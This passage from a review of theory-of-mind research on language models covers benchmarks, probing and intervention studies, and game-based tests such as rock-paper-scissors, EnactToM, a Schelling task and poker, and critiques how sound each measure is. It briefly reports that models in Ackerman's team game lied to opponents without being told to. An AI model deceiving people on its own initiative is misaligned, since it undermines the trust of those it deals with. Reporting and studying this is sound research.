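Both people and models were more likely to name the object's original location after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the size of the human effect was in the middle of the models' range. This may be because writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false claims, so the association can be learned from text. A benchmark that always asks what a character "thinks" may therefore make false beliefs slightly easier to attribute, for both people and models.

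### Testing for a theory instead of answers

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest of the three definitions, testing whether a model applies one causal account of minds everywhere, even if that account differs from the human one.

In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He should walk to the basket only if he believes the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o predicted his choice for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its predictions agreed best with a model that combines costs, beliefs and desires, and less well with simplified models, including one that always predicts the box, which is the right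 answer in 85% of cases.

In MovieWorld, the character is at a film festival and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Genres replace fruit and waiting replaces walking, so each combination has an exact counterpart in ContainerWorld. If GPT-4o applied the same theory to both, its answers in one should predict its answers in the other. When GPT-4o predicted actions, the correlation was only 0.48, so its predictions in one world account for about 23% of the variation in the other. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

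The last check was for consistency within a single world. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes apples, it should also predict that he will walk to the basket when told that he likes apples. Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but imperfect agreement alone does not show that.

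The comparison between the two worlds also has weaknesses. Walking 50 steps is much less of a burden than waiting an extra 85 minutes, so someone with a consistent theory could make different predictions in each world. The researchers deliberately avoided using human answers as the standard, so nobody knows how closely people's answers in the two worlds would correlate. They also tested only one model, in November 2024. The weak correlation for desires is still a warning for anyone who wants to use such a model to infer preferences, because the superficial details of a situation should not affect the inference that much.

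### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also investigate how a model reaches its answers by examining the numbers it computes along the way. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) does this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of the paper's stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in front of her or without her noticing. The model reads the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk."

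The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. For the activity *x* of one attention head (a component that carries information between words), a probe calculates

P(statement is true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. One set of probes had to say whether the statement was true in reality and another whether it was true from Noor's point of view. Many heads revealed the reality. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes a similar separation in a model that processes video.

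A probe can show that a model's internal activity contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activity in the direction that marks a statement as true according to the character but false in reality. Its accuracy on false-belief questions doubled from 33% to 66%, while a push in a random direction had no effect. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, so the push probably also made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs where there were none. But the share of stories in which it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, which a change in bias alone would not have produced.

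*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces how a language model, mainly Llama-3-70B, works out what a character believes. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the markers for the character and the object together at the word for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks back to where their markers are stored, finds that the answer is the second drink, and then looks back again to fetch the word "coffee". If the story states that one character can observe the other, the model uses another lookback to retrieve what the observed character did.

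An experiment tested this by copying the model's activity at the end of the question from a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, into the original. When the activity came from a late layer, the model answered "tea", as expected if the answer itself had been copied. When it came from somewhat earlier layers, the model answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, so the copied activity must have contained a pointer to "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink. A probe for the final answer would not have shown this intermediate step.

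This explains how the model succeeds but not why it fails, because the experiments used sets of 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The stories are also very simple, with two characters and two objects, though the researchers found the same mechanism in two other models and in BigToM's stories.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides the clearest example of what an intervention adds. It tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the colour words, a probe could tell with 100% accuracy whether a colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. From the probe alone, a researcher might conclude that the model separates belief from reality at those words.

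Steele and colleagues reached a different conclusion by intervening on the model's activity. They found a small part of it, which they call a slot, that determines which colour the model names. When they trained the intervention on questions about Anna's belief, it worked almost as well on questions about reality, so the slot stores a colour but doesn't control whether it is the real one or the one in Anna's belief. That choice happens later, at the end of the question, in what they call a router. When they copied the router's activity from a text about another object in another colour, the model switched from the real colour to the one in Anna's belief, and never named the colour from the other text. When they removed the router's activity for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero.

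These sentences state Anna's belief outright, so the model only has to keep two labelled facts separate. Steele and colleagues also used texts where the model had to infer a belief from what the character saw. Changing which event the character had seen changed the answer in about 99% of cases. The texts came from a few templates. One of the checks on the router also failed for the Qwen models.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that models only match surface patterns. At least in short stories, some models work out an answer from what each character did and saw. But the mechanism does not seem specific to minds. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same kind of slot and router handles fiction, hypothetical situations and different points in time. That would be a problem if the goal were a dedicated theory of mind, but the Cooperative AI agenda only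 requires an agent to take the other's beliefs into account.

### Scores for the benchmarks as measures

Of the five tests, soundness matters most here. Like the false-belief stories, these benchmarks cannot show whether a model uses what it infers about others, or whether doing so leads to joint gains. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because of a related limitation: they do not directly test how a model adapts to new partners.

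| Benchmark | Criticism it withstood | Criticism that still stands | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM and BigToM | BigToM pairs true with false beliefs, so a fixed answer fails | Very small models solve both after training | Weak |
| FANToM and Common-ToM | Small trained models score only 49–66% | On FANToM, a record of who heard what removes most of GPT-4o's deficit | Partial |
| MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM | Some errors of reasoning remain when the record is correct | Most errors disappear with the program's help, on MMToM-QA mainly those about goals | Weak for belief reasoning alone, partial for the whole task |
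| The passages used by Trott and colleagues | True-belief controls and balanced wording rule out the simplest shortcuts | All 12 scenarios share one plot | Partial, though the best controlled |
| ContainerWorld and MovieWorld | A model cannot pass by imitating human answers in one setting | No human comparison, and unequal costs in the two worlds | Partial |

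## Tests that require acting on another agent's beliefs

A model may correctly answer questions about a partner's beliefs but fail to use those answers when choosing an action. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks cannot detect this failure, so Riemer and colleagues wanted tests in which the model must act and the right action depends on the other agent. Several groups have since built such tests.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

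Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, by the distance between what the agent did and what the model predicted. In their experiments this is simply the percentage of wrong predictions, but the definition also covers predictions of goals, beliefs or emotions. They measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the other agent, by regret:

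Δ = Σ (bₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward the model earns in round *t*, bₜ is the reward it would have earned with the best response to this partner, and the sum runs over all rounds.

In the first experiment, a language model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, paper earns 1 point per round, while an even mixture of the three moves earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round. The researchers also separately prompted the model to predict the partner's next move, then calculated the regret of a player who always chose the best reply to those predictions.

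| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors with an error rate of only 3.2%, but played almost at random. Acting on its predictions would have lost it very few points. When the opponent plays rock, a player who wrongly expects paper plays scissors and loses, which is 2 points worse than winning. A player who wrongly expects scissors plays rock and draws, which is 1 point worse. An error therefore loses about 1.5 points on average, so a 3.2% error rate gives a regret of about 0.05 points per round.

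Regret helps define the 2020 agenda's phrase "adequately takes into account". How much regret is still adequate is a matter of choice, but a model that hardly beats a random player after 100 identical moves has clearly not taken its prediction into account. Implicit predictions also count under the agenda. This matters for the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (last row of the table), which often mispredicted the partner when asked, yet played almost perfectly. A question-only benchmark would have ranked it well below Llama 2.

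Riemer and colleagues also tried putting the prediction in the prompt. This did not help Mixtral, whose regret rose slightly to 0.64. When they gave Llama 3 70B the move its partner would actually make, its regret was 0.24, or 0.15 if the prompt stressed maximising the reward. The simple program still did better without this information. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3 did much better when the prompt left out either the payoffs or the history of the game, which suggests that long prompts are at least as much of a problem for it as reasoning about other agents.

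The simple program's success also calls the test's name into question. The program counts moves and learns which replies score well, and few people would say that it attributes beliefs to anybody. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definition requires adaptation but not an explicit model of the partner.

For Cooperative AI, a bigger problem is that regret counts only the model's own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that keeps cooperating with a partner who always cooperates has high regret, because defecting would earn it more. The distilled R1 did very badly against tit-for-tat, which is a more relevant partner because it reciprocates. The model predicted 89% of its partner's moves, but its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, the model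 had lower regret than the program with the same kind of partner (0.05 against 0.47).

Riemer and colleagues expect that further training would easily remove the failures in such small games. But they argue that a deployed model has to adapt from the conversation alone, because companies do not retrain their models for every user.

### Predicting behaviour when asked

Predicting what a person with a given belief will do is an intermediate skill between naming the belief and acting on it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this skill with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

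The stories cover ten kinds of everyday situation, such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws and the contents of locked phones. They avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which might reveal what the question is about. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators approved in every respect.

| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) |
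|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so uncertainty alone cannot explain the result. It consistently blamed people for failing to act on facts they had no way of knowing. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote several paragraphs about the danger of the snake and reached the same answer.

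SimpleToM shares a flaw with Kosinski's first stories. The main character is unaware of the key fact in every story, so a model that always answers "not aware" and "reasonable" gets full marks on two of the three questions. A model could also get the behaviour question right by ignoring the first sentence, which mentions the mould, since a shopper would ordinarily pay for her chips. This probably helps to explain why the very small models that Soubki and Rambow trained scored 97–100%. A high score on SimpleToM is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. Low scores are more informative, because the models' knowledge of the mould led them to wrong answers even though an easy shortcut was available.

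### Missing ability or missing use

A model that recognises that a person is unaware of a fact but mispredicts their behaviour may be unable to infer the behaviour from the lack of awareness, or it may be able to but fail to do so. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to distinguish between these explanations using three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions.

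A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%. In Gu and colleagues' version, the reminder repeats the awareness question and the model's own answer, so it gives the model no new information. It had a similar effect on larger models, raising GPT-4o from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less. A good part of the gap on behaviour questions therefore comes from models failing to use what they have already inferred.

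Llama's 34-point gain is weaker evidence than it seems. Its score of 63.2% is only 13 points above guessing, and the reminder may mainly have stopped the mould from distracting the model. Its skills also did not always improve together. When Saxena and colleagues instead showed Llama a solved example from a similar story, its behaviour score rose to 66.0% but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

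Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over several scenes. Even when given tables of the correct mental states, the three models answered only 14.5% to 42.2% of the questions correctly. Telling the models what people believe therefore doesn't seem to be enough for them to reason about how those beliefs change. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the models lack this ability, because a different prompt or method might still bring it out.

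The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same Llama model on the same benchmark, a gap of about 50 points rather than 70.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) more cleanly separates knowing what another agent believes from acting on that knowledge. In its text game, the model and a teammate play against two opponents. Objects move between containers while people enter and leave a room, and then the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the player answers, the model may tell somebody what a container holds, ask somebody, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point.

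Suppose the teammate sees an apple go into the bag and then leaves, and an opponent replaces the apple with a ball. Telling the teammate what is in the bag is worth half a point. If the teammate's belief is already true, telling them wastes half a point, so the game has the true-belief controls that SimpleToM lacks.

Ackerman tested how well 28 models act on other players' beliefs, running some of them both with and without written reasoning. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance without reasoning, while the most recent ones matched ten human participants. The best models were nearly perfect when they could reason in writing. Models answering without reasoning became less accurate when the scenarios included more changes in who knew what, but irrelevant events had little effect, which suggests that the models were keeping track of knowledge.

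He then ran two controls on several capable models without written reasoning:

| Task | Acts correctly in the normal game | Acts correctly when given a list of who knows what | States the knowledge correctly when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the teammate know the contents? | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Is the teammate's belief true or false? | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Do I know the contents myself? | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

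In the second row, the models could state the false belief and could act on a list, but often failed when they had to work out the belief and choose an action in one step. Written reasoning fixes this because the model effectively makes the list for itself, and many current models reason in writing by default. In the third row, by contrast, the models without written reasoning often failed to recognise that something might have changed after they had left the room, so they had no correct belief to act on.

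The models that reasoned in writing also lied to opponents without being told to, sometimes at the right moment. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones.

### EnactToM's household tasks

In Ackerman's game, the model makes a single choice. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks in a simulated 3D house, mostly for teams of two or three agents. Each agent has private information, may enter only some rooms and can send very few messages.

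In one task, a team has to put a picture frame on the right kitchen cabinet. The first agent knows the right one is cabinet 43 but may not enter the kitchen. The second knows the frame is in the closet but may not enter the closet. The third can enter both rooms but knows neither fact. The obvious solution is for the first agent to send the cabinet's number at once.

In the recorded attempt, the first agent spent 15 turns on other chores. Meanwhile, the second agent guessed cabinet 40 and told the third to put the frame there. When the first agent sent the right number, the third had no messages left and the episode was nearly over. The first agent apparently never considered that its teammates lacked the number and would have to guess.

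A run succeeds if every object ends up in the required state. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what their teammates know. Juneja and colleagues included only tasks that agents could complete when each of them had all the information, so poor navigation is less likely to explain the failures.

The 300 tasks are split into a standard set and a hard set. All seven models scored 0.0% on the hard tasks, where a task counts as solved only if the model completes it in all three runs, but they averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. The table instead gives averages over single runs, in per cent.

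| Model | Standard: completes the task | Standard: answers belief questions | Hard: completes the task | Hard: answers belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
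| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

The headline comparison scores action strictly and knowledge leniently. When both are scored on single runs, the averages are 5.2% for action and 45.0% for knowledge. When both require three correct runs out of three, the averages are 0.0% and 16.4%. The gap on the hard tasks appears under both measures, but on the strict one it is smaller than in the headline comparison.

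On the standard tasks, models showed no average gap between answering the belief questions correctly and completing the tasks. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, Kimi and DeepSeek completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. The gap on the hard tasks is partly due to the questions, since the average score on the belief questions more than doubled from the standard to the hard set. These results do not support a general rule that models can identify what their partners believe but fail to act on it.

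Juneja and colleagues also created the tasks in a way that lowers scores. A coding agent wrote them after seeing example tasks, and 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set were ones that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed. This keeps the benchmark difficult as models improve. But tasks based on past failures show where models are weak, not how often those weaknesses matter in ordinary work.

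The sample also seems smaller than the stated 150 tasks per set. The overall scores for three runs are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 tasks. Some runs are missing for Kimi, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, and the researchers counted these as failures.

Their analysis of 40 failed runs is more useful than the headline result. They traced 37 of the failures to poor handling of who knew what, such as sending a scarce message to someone who could not receive it or asking a teammate to work in a forbidden room. In some of these runs, the agents may simply have lost track of the situation, as Yi and colleagues found in story benchmarks.

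They also count it as a failure when agents reveal conflicting private goals early, because teammates can then block those goals. This is debatable from the point of view of Cooperative AI, because two agents that say at the start that they want the fridge closed when the team needs it open at least make a compromise possible.

### Agreeing on a word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a test without the house or the messages. The test, called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, is named after Schelling points, which are options that people choose because they expect others to choose them too. Two copies of a language model each get a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word.

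For example, one player might be a tailor and the other a surgeon, with the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows, and both players' prompts include this information.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own profession, and the tailor can foresee this |
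| Neither | Bicycle | It belongs to neither profession |

In the second condition, the tailor has to give up "fabric" and also the apparent compromise, "stitches", because the surgeon has no reason to look for a compromise. Players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, and would pick the same word in one out of four.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near 100% in the first two conditions. In the third, where neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 14 models reached the expected word in only 20–30% of games in the second condition, usually because the informed player did not account for what the other player didn't know. In the third condition, players tended to choose a word from their own profession. In many games, both players described the situation correctly but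 still failed to agree, the same gap between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues had found.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead needs some caution because the same model wrote the scenarios. The expected words may have been easier for it to produce because it had generated them, and it played only with a copy of itself. It also judged the quality of the models' written reasoning, so those judgments are weaker evidence than the count of matching words, which needs no judge. Except for the two Gemini models, all the models tested were open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so the comparison is mostly between one leading model and much smaller ones.

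The expected answer in the third condition is also less certain than Rocca and colleagues assume. A surgeon who avoids surgical words still has to choose between "fabric" and "bicycle", and cannot tell from the prompt that "fabric" belongs to the other player. The researchers have not yet tested people, so nobody knows how often two humans would settle on "bicycle".

### Poker players with notebooks

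In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play 20 sessions of poker, each 100 hands long. In ten of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. They described their opponents in all ten and usually also predicted how they would act, for example that one player would fold when others raised late in a hand. Lin and Hou found no such opponent models in the ten sessions without notes.

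They conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind. But they graded the agents largely on the notes the agents wrote, so agents that were not allowed to write notes could hardly have scored above zero. Agents with notes also departed more often from a standard poker strategy, which is better evidence because it suggests that the notes influenced their play.

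Of 56 descriptions of opponents in the notes, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not reliably better than chance. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to discover. These agents had the opposite problem from Llama 2 in rock, paper, scissors, because they acted on their beliefs about the opponent but those beliefs were often wrong.

### Scores on the five tests

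The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, which Ackerman tested. In his game, models went from chance to human level at acting on others' beliefs within about a year, even without written reasoning. The stronger models of late 2026 may therefore not show the failures in the table.

| Test | SimpleToM | Repeated games with simple partners | EnactToM and the Schelling task | Ackerman's game |
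|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Partial: good on awareness, often worse than guessing on behaviour | Pass with fixed partners, though a simple program does as well | Partial: 45.0% of belief questions on hard tasks, 19.1% on standard ones | Pass for other players' beliefs |
| New partners | Not tested: the characters never respond | Partial: the distilled R1 adapted to fixed partners, but to tit-for-tat in only one of three games | Not shown: in the Schelling task, every model met its own copy | Not tested: the other players are characters in a text |
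| Use | Not tested: the model predicts behaviour but does not act | Fail for most models, pass for the distilled R1 with fixed partners | Partial: Gemini 3.1 Pro passes two Schelling conditions, while no model reliably completes EnactToM's hard tasks | Pass for the best models with written reasoning |
| Joint gain | Not tested | Not shown: regret counts only the model's own reward | Partial: some completed tasks and matching words, mostly with shared goals | Partial: gains for the team, at the opponents' expense |
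| Soundness | Weak: fixed answers earn full marks on two of three questions | Partial: clear measures, but long prompts explain some failures | Partial: tasks based on past failures, and scenarios written by the best-scoring model | Partial: strong controls, but a single game and ten human participants |
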